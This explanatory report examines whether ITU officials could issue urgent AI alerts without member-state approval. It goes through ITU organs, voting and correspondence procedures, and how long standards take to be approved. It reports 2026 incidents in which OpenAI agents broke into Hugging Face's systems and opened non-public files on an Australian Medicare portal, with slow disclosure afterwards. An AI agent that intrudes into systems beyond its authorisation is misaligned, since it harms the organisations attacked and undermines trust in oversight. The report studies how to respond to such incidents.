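# Can ITU Staff Issue Urgent AI Alerts Without Member-State Approval?

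## What is the ITU, and what would an urgent AI alert require of it?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications and digital technologies. Governments set it up in 1865 to regulate the telegraph. Today it coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, sets technical standards and helps countries build their networks, according to an ITU release reproduced in Business News This Week's *ITU Plenipotentiary Conference opens in Doha to tackle key global technology challenges* (2026). It also holds a regular artificial intelligence (AI) summit called AI for Good and works on standards for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

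In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems in more than one country, and the organisations they hit learned who was responsible only days or months later. A quick warning might have helped. The ITU is one body that could issue such a warning, since nearly every government belongs to it. But those governments make its decisions, mostly by consensus and at scheduled meetings, and an attack by an AI agent can be over in a weekend. Unless ITU staff could act without asking governments first, the warning would probably come too late to stop anything.

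### Members, organs and officials

The ITU has 194 member governments, which its treaties call Member States. More than 1,000 companies, universities, research institutes and civil society organisations also belong, according to an ITU release carried by Business News This Week (2026). These other members join in the technical work, and the ITU Constitution, its founding treaty, lets them take part in adopting standards. Only governments vote at the conferences that set policy, and each has one vote.

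The Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's supreme organ, brings the Member States together every four years to decide general policy and the strategic plan and to set financial limits. It can also amend the Constitution and the Convention, a companion treaty that sets out what each organ and official does. Between conferences, a Council of 48 elected Member States governs on its behalf, within the powers the conference has delegated. The United States, China and Australia won Council seats for 2027–2030, according to Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026).

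The ITU has three Sectors below these two bodies. The Radiocommunication Sector handles frequencies and orbits, the Telecommunication Standardization Sector handles technical standards, and the Telecommunication Development Sector helps countries whose networks lag behind. Each Sector has standing study groups, in which experts from governments and companies examine technical questions and draft texts. The resulting standards are called Recommendations, and countries follow them voluntarily unless a law or treaty makes them binding. Each Sector also has a Bureau, its permanent staff under an elected director. A General Secretariat, under the Secretary-General and one deputy, serves the whole organisation.

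"ITU staff" therefore means the people in the General Secretariat and the three Bureaux. They work under five elected officials: the Secretary-General, the Deputy Secretary-General and the three Bureau directors. These five form the Coordination Committee, an internal management team whose responsibilities include external relations and public information. Under the ITU Constitution, neither the officials nor their staff may seek or accept instructions from any government. That rule protects them from pressure in their work, but it does not settle whether their work includes warning the world about an AI system.

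The latest Plenipotentiary Conference, held in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026, filled all five of the ITU's elected leadership posts. It re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States as Secretary-General, with 164 of the 173 votes cast, and Seizo Onoe as director of the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau. It also elected Adel Darwish to replace Tomas Lamanauskas as Deputy Secretary-General, Eric Fournier to lead the Radiocommunication Bureau and Nele Leosk to lead the Telecommunication Development Bureau. InfoCom's *Η ITU θέτει προτεραιότητες για AI και ανθεκτικά δίκτυα* (2026) reports that the new terms begin on 15 January 2027, so the outgoing team would be responsible for any alert before then.

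### What "sending an alert" can mean

Suppose a company finds an AI agent breaking into its servers and tells the ITU. Officials could receive the report, check it, relay it to others, or issue their own warning. People loosely call all of these "alerts", but the authority each requires is quite different.

Receiving a report requires the least of the ITU. Staff need an address for reports, someone on duty at all hours to read them, and rules for keeping them confidential. Reading a report doesn't accuse anyone or commit the ITU to anything, so it is hard to see what grounds a government would have to object. The obstacles are practical. Staffing nights and weekends costs money, and a company will report an embarrassing failure only if it trusts the recipient or a law compels it to.

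Checking is harder, because the developer has the records of what its agent did and the victim has the damaged server. The ITU Constitution places obligations on Member States, which must impose them on the telecommunication operators they authorise. An AI company that tests an agent in its own data centre is not obviously such an operator. ITU staff could ask to see the evidence, but its holders could refuse unless governments gave staff a right to demand it. The ITU would also need people able to interpret the evidence.

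Relaying an alert means passing on a warning from a government or another body without judging it. Whoever made the warning remains responsible for its content. Staff need a standing permission that specifies who may send warnings, who receives them, and whether the sender may restrict circulation. Governments could grant this permission once, in advance, so nobody would have to consult them again when an alert arrives. Relaying is harder when a private company sends a warning that names another company. Passing it on can do real damage to the company named, but withholding it means judging its merits.

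An alert is a warning that the ITU issues on its own judgement and in its own name. Staff must decide that the evidence is good enough and the danger serious enough, and the ITU answers for the result. A false alarm could drive away a developer's customers or lead governments to cut off a service that people rely on. A correct alert could still embarrass the government on whose territory the developer works, or the government whose systems failed. An objecting government could cite the opening words of the ITU Constitution, which recognise "the sovereign right of each State to regulate its telecommunication". An official in favour of the alert could cite two clauses of the same treaty. One commits the ITU to promote measures for "the safety of life" through the cooperation of telecommunication services, and the other to collect and publish information on telecommunication matters. But both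 clauses describe the work of the Union as a whole, and neither names an official who may act on it alone. The official would also have to argue that a misbehaving AI agent is a telecommunication matter. That seems plausible for an agent that attacks other people's systems over the internet, but much less so for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

### How fast an alert would have to be

Two incidents in 2026 suggest how quickly an urgent AI alert would have to go out. In the first, agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source. This sequence comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and *Fortune*'s coverage, both from August 2026. James (2026) relays the claim in its title,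 *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. If the ten days are counted from 11 July, they end on 21 July, one day after OpenAI identified the likely source, so most of the delay came from finding the source rather than from telling Hugging Face.

The second incident concerned Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. A later and fuller chronology, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, puts the event between 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. The chronology draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages that an Australian minister tabled in parliament on 23 November, so it can show unusually precisely how long each step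 took. Services Australia, named in the table, is the government agency that runs Medicare.

| Interval | Length | What was happening | Could an alerting body have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** | | | |
| 11 to 16 July | 5 days | The attack, then the victim's public disclosure | Only if Hugging Face had reported privately before it went public |
| 16 to 20 July | 4 days | OpenAI had not yet identified its agents | Perhaps, by asking every developer to check its own agents |
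| **Medicare** | | | |
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach | No |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew and had not told Australia | Only if OpenAI had a duty to report, or chose to |
| 10 to 11 September | About 35 hours | OpenAI's email lay unread in a public inbox | Yes |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia confirmed the weakness | A little, with outside technical help |
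| 15 to 19 September | 4 days | Word spread through the government | Yes |

In the Medicare case, the Prime Minister's office heard of the breach 92 days after it happened, and 83 of those days passed before OpenAI sent its email. No alerting body could have shortened the first part of the delay, because nobody noticed the breach until OpenAI reviewed its old test and training runs. OpenAI then took another four weeks to send the email. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reported that the company attributed those weeks to "validating and investigating the facts". An international reporting desk would have saved time during that period only if OpenAI had been willing or obliged to send it an unconfirmed report.

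The last nine days look different. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and Services Australia found the message in a daily check of the inbox the next afternoon. Validation began on the Monday, after a weekend. Australia's signals intelligence agency heard on 15 September, shortly before Services Australia took the portal offline. The country's AI Safety Institute and its cyber security coordinator heard on 19 September. A round-the-clock desk with a list of the right contacts in each country could have shortened both the wait in the inbox and the slow spread of the news, just by receiving and relaying the message. But a better-run inbox in Canberra would have done the same without an international body. The case for an ITU desk is stronger for countries that have no such office, or whose officials a company in San Francisco would not know how to reach.

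The Medicare breach came about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not yet know about it, so nobody could have warned in June that OpenAI's agents were getting into other people's systems. Such a warning might have put Hugging Face on its guard. In the Hugging Face case, an outside body could most plausibly have shortened the interval from 16 to 20 July. The attack was public by then, and asking every large developer to check what its agents had been doing that weekend might have identified the source sooner. It might equally have changed nothing, because OpenAI could read the disclosure itself.

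The Australian papers also show a risk of having the ITU issue warnings in its own name. On 18 September the head of cyber security at Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". The agency rated the impact as low, and OpenAI's review found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records. An ITU official who published an alert that week would have overridden the Australian government's wishes over an incident it considered minor. Sharing the facts confidentially with other governments might have met less resistance, though Australia would probably have wanted a say in that too.

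How quickly an alert must go out depends on its purpose. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so a warning meant to protect other targets while the agents were still active had to go out within hours, or a day or two at most. A warning meant only to get people to search their records for old intrusions can take a week and still be useful. OpenAI's own disclosure timetables are too slow for an attack in progress. They are six business days for incidents that are ready for disclosure and twelve for those that need a minor investigation, according to press coverage that an Australian ministerial aide quoted in the tabled emails.

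### Whether anyone has proposed an ITU alert

There is no known ITU procedure for sending alerts about AI systems, and no known formal proposal to create one. The ITU produces many working papers, so one may contain a proposal that went unnoticed, but the agency's main statements on AI describe other work. The Secretary-General's 2026 report on AI to the ITU Council groups the agency's activities under three headings: solutions and knowledge, skills and capacity, and standards and policy. The priorities that governments agreed in Doha, as listed by IT-Online, are similar and include no alert function for AI.

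The ITU's newest work on AI agents is about standards. On 9 July 2026, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began, it announced a focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents. According to Nairametrics' *ITU launches global AI identity standards to strengthen trust in autonomous agents* (2026), the group will work on common definitions, ways to establish who or what an agent is, and benchmarks for continuously assessing agents. It will report to the study group responsible for security standards. This work might one day make it easier to trace an agent to its owner, which took OpenAI until 20 July in the Hugging Face case, but it does not make anyone responsible for warning others in the meantime.

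The ITU's work on early warnings uses AI as a tool, but the warnings are about hazards, never about AI systems. Its *Report on activities related to Climate Change Monitoring & Adaptation* (2026) covers the agency's part in Early Warnings for All, a UN initiative on disaster warnings, and a group within that initiative that applies AI to the task.

The closest thing to a proposal is *Call for AI Red Lines* (Hill, 2025), a paper for the ITU expert group that reviews the International Telecommunication Regulations, one of the organisation's binding treaties. Hill asked for treaty provisions on the use of AI in international telecommunication services. These would set out what governments and operators may do with AI. An alert procedure could be attached to them, but it would need separate negotiation.

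ITU officials have warned the public about digital dangers in general terms. In May 2026 the agency released an expert report on what happens when digital systems fail, which raised the prospect of a "digital pandemic". That summer, at a conference in Berlin, Lamanauskas called for more information sharing and better coordination among countries and across digital infrastructure, as Interfax-Ukraine's *ITU попереджає про ризики цифрової пандемії напередодні першого Глобального діалогу* (2026) reported. His examples included broken submarine cables, solar storms and space debris. Such a report or speech names no company and does not call for immediate action, so it tests an official's authority far less than an alert about a particular AI system would.

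The only explicit plan for urgent notices about AI in this period came from a government and bypassed the ITU. The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television appearance in early October 2026 that he was proposing a process for the United States and China to notify each other if something went wrong with AI. He assumed Beijing would agree. Even if it did, a channel between those two governments would not by itself have brought news of the Medicare breach to Australia any sooner.

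## How quickly can the Plenipotentiary Conference and the Council decide?

If governments had to approve each AI alert, alerts would probably go out weeks too late. Between 2020 and 2022, the ITU asked all its Member States at least four times to agree to new dates or a new venue for a conference. The fastest decision took 19 days from the first formal letter to the result, and the others took about ten weeks each. The attack on Hugging Face was over in three days. Governments could respond in time to an attack like that only if they were already meeting or had decided in advance what staff should do.

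### Calling a Plenipotentiary Conference

The Plenipotentiary Conference has the most authority to settle the matter but is the hardest body to assemble. After Doha, the next ordinary conference is due in 2030. The ITU Constitution allows an extraordinary conference in between, with an agenda restricted to specific matters. The previous ordinary conference can schedule one. Otherwise, two-thirds of the Member States must each write to the Secretary-General to request it, or two-thirds must approve a proposal from the Council.

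Two-thirds of the ITU's 194 member states is 130 governments. The best response in the four votes mentioned above came in February 2022, when 132 governments replied and 122 said yes. That vote would have fallen short, even though hardly anyone opposed the proposal, which was to move a conference to Rwanda. The ITU might instead count only governments that currently have the right to vote. There were 173 of these at the time, so the threshold would have been 116. The February 2022 vote would then have passed, but the other three would still have failed.

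Under the ITU's *General Rules of Conferences, Assemblies and Meetings of the Union*, the host government sends invitations one year before a Plenipotentiary Conference opens, and governments should submit their proposals at least four months before it starts. The rules on invitations make no exception for an extraordinary conference, so the shortest time they allow is a year, plus the time it takes to gather 130 governments. In an emergency, governments might agree to overlook the notice period, but they would still need weeks to prepare positions, appoint delegations and travel.

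A conference that is already sitting can move much faster. A proposal needs the support of one other delegation before the meeting may discuss it. More than half of the accredited delegations with voting rights must be present or represented, and the proposal passes if more delegations vote for it than against. A tie defeats it. Abstentions don't count, but if they exceed half of all the votes cast, the meeting postpones the matter. The conference can complete these steps within a day or two once the secretariat has translated and distributed the text. But the Doha conference lasted 19 days in a four-year cycle, so nobody could rely on a conference being in session during a crisis. ITU officials and staff may not submit proposals to the conference, so a government would have to do it for them.

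### Calling the Council

The Council is smaller than the Plenipotentiary Conference and meets more often. Under the *Convention of the International Telecommunication Union*, it holds one ordinary session a year in Geneva, during which it may decide to hold an additional one. It can respond to events while it is sitting, as it did in May 2026 with a resolution on attacks on networks. Between sessions, No. 53 of the Convention lets the Council's chairman call a meeting if a majority of its members (25 of the 48 governments) ask for one.

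The Secretary-General has no power to summon the Council. She acts as its secretary and may speak at its meetings, but she can't vote, and the Council may choose to meet without any officials present. The chairman can call a session on his or her own initiative only to fill a vacancy in the post of Secretary-General or Deputy Secretary-General. The treaty makes no similar provision for when the Secretary-General thinks something dangerous is happening, so she would have to find 25 governments willing to request a session.

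It seems possible for those 25 governments to get a meeting within a week, but it would take unusual agreement among governments that the matter was urgent. The Convention's articles on the Council set no minimum notice for a session between the annual ones. The notice given in 2020 is a rough guide, although it was for online talks with no power to decide anything. On 20 May, the Secretary-General announced the first of these for 9 June, 20 days later. For the next, a letter of 14 September from the ITU (2020) called councillors to a meeting that began on 16 November, nine weeks later. A determined majority could surely meet at shorter notice than either. Many governments have diplomats in Geneva who could attend within days, although the Convention prefers councillors who work in, or answer to, their country's telecommunication administration.

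Even when in session, the Council would need the power to approve an alert. No. 78 of the Convention lets it take any action necessary for "the proper functioning of the Union", as long as the treaties permit it. If existing law allows the ITU to warn people about an AI system, for instance under the clause on collecting and publishing information, the Council could approve an alert by itself. If existing law doesn't address such warnings, the Council must also ask the other member governments.

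### Questions that the treaties do not cover

No. 79 of the ITU Convention allows the Council to take "any necessary steps" to provisionally resolve a question that the treaties don't cover and that cannot wait for the next competent conference. A majority of the Member States must agree.

An AI alert fits some of this quite well. The next ordinary Plenipotentiary Conference is due in 2030, so it would be easy to show that the question cannot wait. The treaties don't mention AI agents. Because the solution is provisional, a government could accept it without conceding that the ITU should have the power permanently.

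Governments could disagree about what it means for the treaties not to "cover" a question. A supporter of the alert would say that the treaties do not mention a new kind of danger, which is the situation No. 79 exists for. An opponent could reply that the treaties leave AI out because the ITU deals with telecommunication and AI was never its business. On that view, No. 79 lets the Council fill a gap in the telecommunication rules but not take on a new subject. Governments would be arguing about the ITU's powers while being asked to approve a warning.

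It is also somewhat unclear how to count the majority. In certain votes by letter, governments that do not reply are not counted, but the Convention's list of those votes does not include No. 79. Read strictly, then, a decision under No. 79 needs a majority of all 194 Member States, or 98 governments, and not replying has the same effect as voting no. All four votes of 2020–2022 would have met this test, but two would have had only three votes to spare, even though almost nobody opposed them. The ITU could instead apply its usual counting method by analogy, which would make a majority much easier to reach.

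### Voting by letter

The ITU calls a written poll of its members a consultation by correspondence. Each government has one vote, as at a conference. Under No. 47 of the Convention, if more than half of the governments consulted reply in time, a majority of those voting yes or no decides. If half or fewer reply, the ITU holds another round, and that result stands however few governments take part.

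When the ITU consults its members, it measures replies against the number of governments with the right to vote, not against all 194 members. In 2024, 179 governments had that right and the ITU required 90 replies (ITU, 2024). With only 89, it would have needed another round. If each round lasted six weeks, a decision that took two rounds would take twelve weeks. In the final round, a vote of 21 to 20 would be enough to bind all 194 members.

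The six-week figure comes from the General Rules. When a quarter of the Member States ask for an extra standardization assembly, the Secretary-General must give all Member States six weeks to say whether they agree. If there is no majority for the proposed place and dates, governments get another six weeks to settle the points in dispute. The General Rules apply the same procedure "by analogy" to changes in a conference's place or dates. They don't impose six weeks on every vote by letter, and No. 47 of the Convention leaves the time limits to the Council. But governments have four months to reply when a state outside the United Nations applies to join the ITU between conferences.

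Since the Council may set the limit, it could in theory give governments two days to vote on an AI alert, but many would not reply. A letter from Geneva has to reach the right official, who may need to consult a foreign ministry, a security agency and perhaps a minister. Governments that dislike the alert would also have a reason to stay silent, because too few replies would force another round. In August 2020 the ITU needed 87 replies and received 103, so another 17 silent governments would have forced a further round. They could not have blocked the decision permanently this way, but delaying a time-critical warning may be as effective as blocking it.

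### What happened in 2020–2022

When Covid-19 kept councillors from travelling to Geneva in the spring of 2020, the ITU had to work out whether the Council could take decisions online. The secretariat first suggested a virtual session, with a list of caveats, including that it would be a one-off and set no precedent (ITU, 2020). Thirty-six of the 48 Council members replied (ITU, 2020). Many supported an online session in June, with a shorter physical one later in the year, and one preferred to wait until everybody could meet in person.

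On 20 May 2020 Houlin Zhao, then Secretary-General, postponed the Council's physical session and invited councillors to a "virtual consultation". According to the ITU's *Postponement of the 2020 physical session of the Council* (2020), the consultation would be "non-decisional" and would produce only proposed conclusions for a later session to approve. If councillors could not reach consensus and a single Council member objected to a conclusion, the item would wait for that session. If an item was too urgent to wait, councillors could recommend a vote by letter, which a simple majority of the Council would decide.

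The Convention may not have allowed those votes. Under No. 54, the Council takes decisions "only in session", though while in session it may exceptionally agree to decide a specific issue by correspondence. The virtual consultation was not a session, and the ITU relied instead on Rule 3.2 of the Council's rules of procedure. Arguably, the Council gave its permission in advance when it adopted that rule, but No. 54 refers to specific issues rather than a general permission. The ITU still treated the results as valid Council decisions, which suggests some room to improvise when nearly everyone wants the same outcome. A government that opposed an AI alert would have good reason to challenge such a vote on these grounds.

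The online format did not in itself prevent decisions. The standardization study groups had been meeting online since March 2020. According to the ITU (2020), participants agreed at the start of each meeting that it could take decisions by consensus, and the ITU's Legal Adviser endorsed the practice.

Councillors then had to deal with two large meetings that the pandemic had disrupted. The World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, which oversees the ITU's standards work, was due to meet in Hyderabad, India, in November 2020, and the World Telecommunication Development Conference was due to meet in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia, in 2021 (ITU, *Places and dates of WTSA-20, WTDC-21, and PP-22*, 2019). To change these arrangements, the ITU had to poll the Council and then all Member States.

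| Change | Letter to the Council | Letter to all Member States | Result announced | Total time | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardization assembly moved to February–March 2021 | 26 June 2020 | 3 August, with replies due by 31 August | 2 September 2020 | 68 days | 103 of 173: 101 yes, 0 no |
| Standardization assembly moved again, to March 2022 | 27 November 2020 | 22 December, with replies due by 1 February | 3 February 2021 | 68 days | 108 of 170: 106 yes, 1 no |
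| Development conference moved to June 2022 | 15 April 2021 | 14 May | 24 June 2021 | 70 days | 103 of 172: 101 yes, 1 no |
| Development conference moved to Kigali, Rwanda | 2 February 2022 | 9 February, with replies due by 18 February | 21 February 2022 | 19 days | 132 of 173: 122 yes, 4 no |

The remaining replies were abstentions. The ITU's *Change of dates of WTSA-20 and Agenda of WRC-23* (2020) gives the dates for the assembly's first move, and its *Results of consultations on Change of dates of WTSA-20* (2020) gives the count. Governments had four weeks to answer the August letter instead of six, and the ITU still accepted the outcome. It had spent more than five weeks on the Council's vote before it wrote to everybody else, so consulting the wider membership took less than half of the 68 days.

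The new dates were later changed. When councillors met online again in November 2020, India proposed March 2022, and the ITU restarted the consultations. The ITU's *Consultation by correspondence on outcomes of discussions of the second Virtual consultation* (2020) gave Council members until 21 December to reply. The next day, the ITU sent *Change of dates of WTSA-20* (2020) to all Member States, who had almost six weeks to reply. The ITU's *Results of consultations on Change of dates of WTSA-20* (2021) gives the required number of replies as 85 out of 170, exactly half, although the Convention requires more than half. The ITU received 108 replies, enough under either rule.

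The development conference followed a similar path at first. Council members approved its postponement by 43 votes to 2, according to the ITU's *Result of the consultation by correspondence on change of dates* (2021), and the wider vote appears in the ITU's *Results of consultation on the change of dates of WTDC-21* (2021). Then Addis Ababa was no longer a feasible venue, and the ITU needed a new host with the June 2022 dates only months away.

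This time the process was much quicker. Rwanda offered Kigali on 30 January 2022. Three days later, the ITU's *Consultation by correspondence on the change of place and dates* (2022) went to Council members, who had six days to reply. The ITU announced their approval on 9 February. The same day, it sent all Member States a second letter with the same title, giving them nine days to reply. Council members didn't have to vote again, because their earlier replies counted in the wider poll unless they said otherwise. The ITU's *Results of the consultation by correspondence on the change of place* (2022) came out the Monday after the deadline.

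More governments replied in nine days than had replied in four weeks in 2020. A short deadline evidently doesn't have to reduce turnout, at least when the question is simple and governments have heard about it beforehand. In this case, the Council's chairman had written to councillors on 6 December 2021 about the need to examine options, and they agreed informally on 21 January that Addis Ababa would not work. The decision took 77 days from the December letter. The 19 days cover only the formal vote, after most of the persuading was over. An AI alert would have to begin without this earlier discussion, and the evidence would be new to nearly everyone asked to judge it.

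One change needed no new poll of this kind. On 8 September 2021, Zhao informed governments that India had withdrawn its invitation and that the standardization assembly would meet in Geneva on the dates already agreed. The ITU's *World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA-20)* (2021) announced the new venue without asking governments to vote on it. Under the General Rules, when a conference has no host government, the Secretary-General organises it at the ITU's headquarters, with Switzerland's agreement. Because governments had already agreed to this rule, Zhao could act as soon as India withdrew. An AI alert could work in the same way if governments agreed beforehand on when staff should send one.

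### The choice of Doha

A later argument over a venue shows how much the rules favour existing arrangements. In 2026 the Council discussed whether to hold the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha as planned, given the possible risks of meeting there. According to the Regional Commonwealth in the field of Communications (RCC), Azerbaijan, Belarus, Russia and Uzbekistan wanted the conference to stay in Qatar and pointed to what a move would cost the Member States. Algeria, for the African group, and Sudan, for the Arab group, also asked the ITU to keep the current plans. About thirty councillors, a majority of the Council, spoke in favour of Doha, as did roughly a dozen governments attending as observers. The discussion also covered how the ITU might cancel the conference.

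The conference went ahead in Doha, which required no new decision from the wider membership. To move it, the Council or at least a quarter of the Member States would have had to propose a change, and a majority of the Member States would then have had to accept it. Judging by Kigali, that takes about three weeks when almost everyone agrees. With an AI alert, governments that wanted the ITU to stay quiet would have the same advantage as those that wanted to keep Doha, because no alert would go out unless enough of the others acted.

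### Votes and consensus

A majority is legally enough for most of these decisions, but the ITU tries hard to avoid outvoting anyone, and this takes time even when little is at stake. The ITU's *Compilation of the outcomes of discussions of the virtual consultations of councillors* (2021) shows that councillors took six months to approve "Accelerating digital transformation in challenging times" as the theme for World Telecommunication and Information Society Day, an annual awareness day. They put off discussing the theme in June 2020, returned to it in November, and then sent it to a vote by letter that ran until 21 December. Councillors took longer over harder questions. In June 2021 they deferred until the Council's 2022 session a decision about hiring outside consultants to examine the ITU's trade events, according to the ITU (2022).

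Governments have also protected their time to prepare. In November 2020, after a joint paper from Azerbaijan, Belarus, Russia and Uzbekistan, councillors agreed that if the secretariat published a document less than 30 days before a meeting, they would still discuss it but would not start a formal vote related to it until a month after publication. This is reasonable for budgets and staffing plans, which small delegations need time to read. But an urgent proposal from staff would nearly always miss the 30-day deadline. If councillors applied the same rule to a request for an AI alert, they could not start a vote on it until a month after it was published.

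In return, governments get a better chance that everyone will carry out the decision. The ITU has no police and depends on governments to apply its rules at home. A government that has agreed to something is more likely to do it than one that has lost a vote. The lopsided results of 2020–2022 are consistent with this approach, since hardly any opposition was left by the time of each formal vote. They can't show that consensus improved compliance, because changing the date of a conference requires very little of anyone.

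Agreement among governments matters less for an alert than for a treaty. A company that reads a warning about an AI agent can check its own servers whether or not its government voted for the warning. Consensus would matter more if the alert asked governments to act, for example by disconnecting a service or making a developer hand over its records. The developer's home government would then have to cooperate, and outvoting it would make that harder. The United States and China are both members of the new Council, and either could lose a vote there. Under the terms of the 2020 online consultations, however, either could have sent the item to a later session just by objecting.

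## How long do the study groups take to agree a standard?

The study groups could approve a finished format for AI alerts in about five weeks if no member asked for changes. Counting from the first proposal, it would more likely take a year or more, because each group meets only once or twice a year and governments would probably treat a warning about somebody's AI system as a policy matter, which requires a slower procedure. Study groups have no role in sending warnings, but they would have to agree the format before an attack so that a warning could go out in a form its recipients already understood.

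An alert needs a message format, so that a duty officer can see at once which AI system is involved and what it has done. It also needs a severity scale and a procedure for contacting the right people, so that a message doesn't sit unread in a public inbox as OpenAI's did in the Medicare case. The study groups can write all three into a Recommendation, but they cannot require anyone to use them.

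### Getting the work started

In 2024 the ten study groups of the standardization sector held 16 meetings between them, according to ITU (2025). The sector approved 381 new and revised Recommendations and related texts between July 2024 and May 2025. The Bureau's staff organise the meetings, publish the drafts and manage the deadlines, but they depend on members to send in proposals. The Bureau rates a shortage of proposals as a high-impact risk.

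A study group can seek approval only for standards on topics already assigned to it, which the ITU calls Questions. If no existing Question covers AI alerts, members would need a new one. Resolution 1 of the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (ITU, 2022) sets out the procedure. Members at the study group meeting must reach consensus, and normally at least four must promise to support the work. The Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group, which oversees the study groups' programme, then reviews the Question. It meets every nine months, according to ITU's *About TSAG*.

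The Bureau director can skip that review for an urgent Question after consulting the chairs concerned, unless the Question has policy or regulatory implications. Governments must also approve Questions with such implications. They have two months to reply, and at least 70 per cent of the replies must be in favour. The study group may start drafting in the meantime, so a new Question need not delay the standard by much.

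### The alternative approval process

Most ITU technical standards go through the alternative approval process, which Recommendation ITU-T A.8 sets out. ITU's *Report of the second meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2023) lists the stages, and the edition of A.8 approved in January 2024 did not change the process, according to ITU (2024).

The process begins with "consent", when a study group or one of its working parties agrees that a draft is mature enough to approve. The Bureau director then announces a last call, a four-week period in which governments and companies can comment. The ITU's *About AAP* describes the announcement emails as biweekly, so a draft may wait briefly before its four weeks begin. If the only comments concern typing errors, the ITU treats the standard as approved when the period ends, without a vote or another meeting.

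Any other comment stops this automatic approval. If the next study group meeting is close, the chair can leave the matter until then. Otherwise the experts try to resolve the comments. They normally have two weeks to compile the comments, but no fixed time to resolve them. The director then announces an additional three-week review. If nobody raises anything further, the standard is approved.

If there are more comments, the draft goes to the next study group meeting, which the director must announce at least three weeks ahead. Delegates try to reach a decision that nobody opposes. If they fail, the standard still passes unless two or more of the governments present oppose it. A government may also ask for up to four weeks after the meeting to decide.

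### The traditional approval process

The slower route gives governments more control. It begins when a study group or working party "determines" that a draft is mature. The director must then notify all members at least three months before the meeting that will decide on it, and the full text must be available in the ITU's official languages at least one month before the meeting.

Meanwhile, the director asks governments whether the study group may consider the draft for approval. Companies have no say at this stage. The consultation closes seven working days before the meeting, and at least 70 per cent of the replies must be in favour. If nobody replies, the draft goes ahead, so governments can't delay it by staying silent, unlike in the first round of a consultation by correspondence.

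However, a single government can block a standard at the meeting, because the decision must be unopposed. The alternative process requires two. A delegation may ask for four more weeks here too, and the director then has up to four weeks to announce the result. If members can't agree, the draft goes to the next standardization assembly, due in 2028.

The slower route is unlikely to get quicker before 2028. ITU's *WTSA Resolutions, Opinions and Actions* shows that the 2024 assembly kept the 2022 edition of Resolution 1. The ITU work programme schedules the next revision for 2028 and gives it low priority.

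### How long approval takes in practice

The alternative process takes two months on average and can take as little as five weeks, according to ITU's *Standards approval*. *About TSAG* gives a similar average of about nine weeks for ordinary standards, and about nine months for those that might have policy or regulatory implications. These figures seem to cover only approval and not drafting, which may well take longer. ITU appears to publish no average for the whole path from a new work item to an approved standard.

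The alternative process can be fast. Light Reading's *ITU Speeds Standards Process* reported that the ITU opened a last call on more than 25 texts on 29 January 2001 and took comments until 28 February. Two standards for connections at telephone exchanges drew only positive comments and were the first approved under the process. An AI alert format would probably attract more criticism, because it would be new and would affect powerful companies. In August 2025, an ITU announcement listed 54 texts in the alternative process, of which 25 had been approved.

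The ITU also publishes a list of texts in the traditional process, so the nine-month average can be checked against real cases. Study Group 17, which handles security, approved a batch of standards on 11 December 2025, about eight months after the director announced them in April. The next batch took about six months, from December 2025 to 10 June 2026. Another study group's framework for AI-generated content took eight months. The quickest recent case on the list is a standard for quantum-secured networks, announced in July 2026 and approved about three months later, on 19 October.

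Delays can be much longer. In March 2025 the director announced several standards on the "internet of things", meaning everyday equipment connected to a network. Most were approved that September, but one, on data security for power grids, was not approved until May 2026. A text can also stall because members disagree. According to ITU (2026), a revision of the study groups' working methods went forward in January 2026 with two issues still contentious. It was still awaiting approval in mid-November.

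### Which route an AI alert format would take

Under Resolution 1, a standard goes through the traditional process if the standard has policy or regulatory implications, or if there is any doubt about its scope. The resolution's examples are charges between operators and plans for telephone numbers and addresses. It doesn't mention AI or emergency warnings, so members would have to decide whether a standard for AI alerts belongs in the traditional process.

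A bare message format might qualify for the quicker route, because a standard for where to put an AI system's name and how to write the time of an incident regulates nobody. The severity scale is harder to keep technical, because governments might expect companies to shut a system down once an incident reached a certain level. A contact procedure would also raise the question of which ministry or agency speaks for a country. Even if none of this were binding, a government could fairly say that the scope was in doubt.

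Study Group 17 also put four AI-related texts into the slower, traditional process on 10 June 2026, including security requirements for AI systems and security guidelines for generative AI services. All four were still pending on 14 November. This does not strongly suggest that members consider AI especially sensitive, because the 44 texts then in the process also included standards for monitoring crops and soil, which seem far less sensitive.

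Members at a study group meeting can change the route by consensus, and if they can't agree, governments can vote on it. So a majority of governments might keep an alert format on the quicker route at first, but a single government could still slow it down. That government could comment during the last call and again during the additional review, which would send the draft to a meeting. There it could declare that the text had policy or regulatory implications. Under Recommendation A.8, the draft would then have to move to the traditional process or go through another last call.

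### An AI alert format proposed in January 2027

Suppose a government proposes an AI alert format in January 2027 and an existing Question covers it. In the best case, the draft is finished and the right study group is meeting that month. If the group gives its consent on Friday 29 January and the director opens the last call on Monday 1 February, the format could be approved on 1 March. If members comment and the experts resolve the comments within two weeks, the additional review would end in early April.

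On the traditional route, governments would need three months' notice of the same draft. If every government received the announcement on 1 February, the deciding meeting could open on Monday 3 May and approve the format that week. If a delegation asked for more time, the decision could be delayed until early June.

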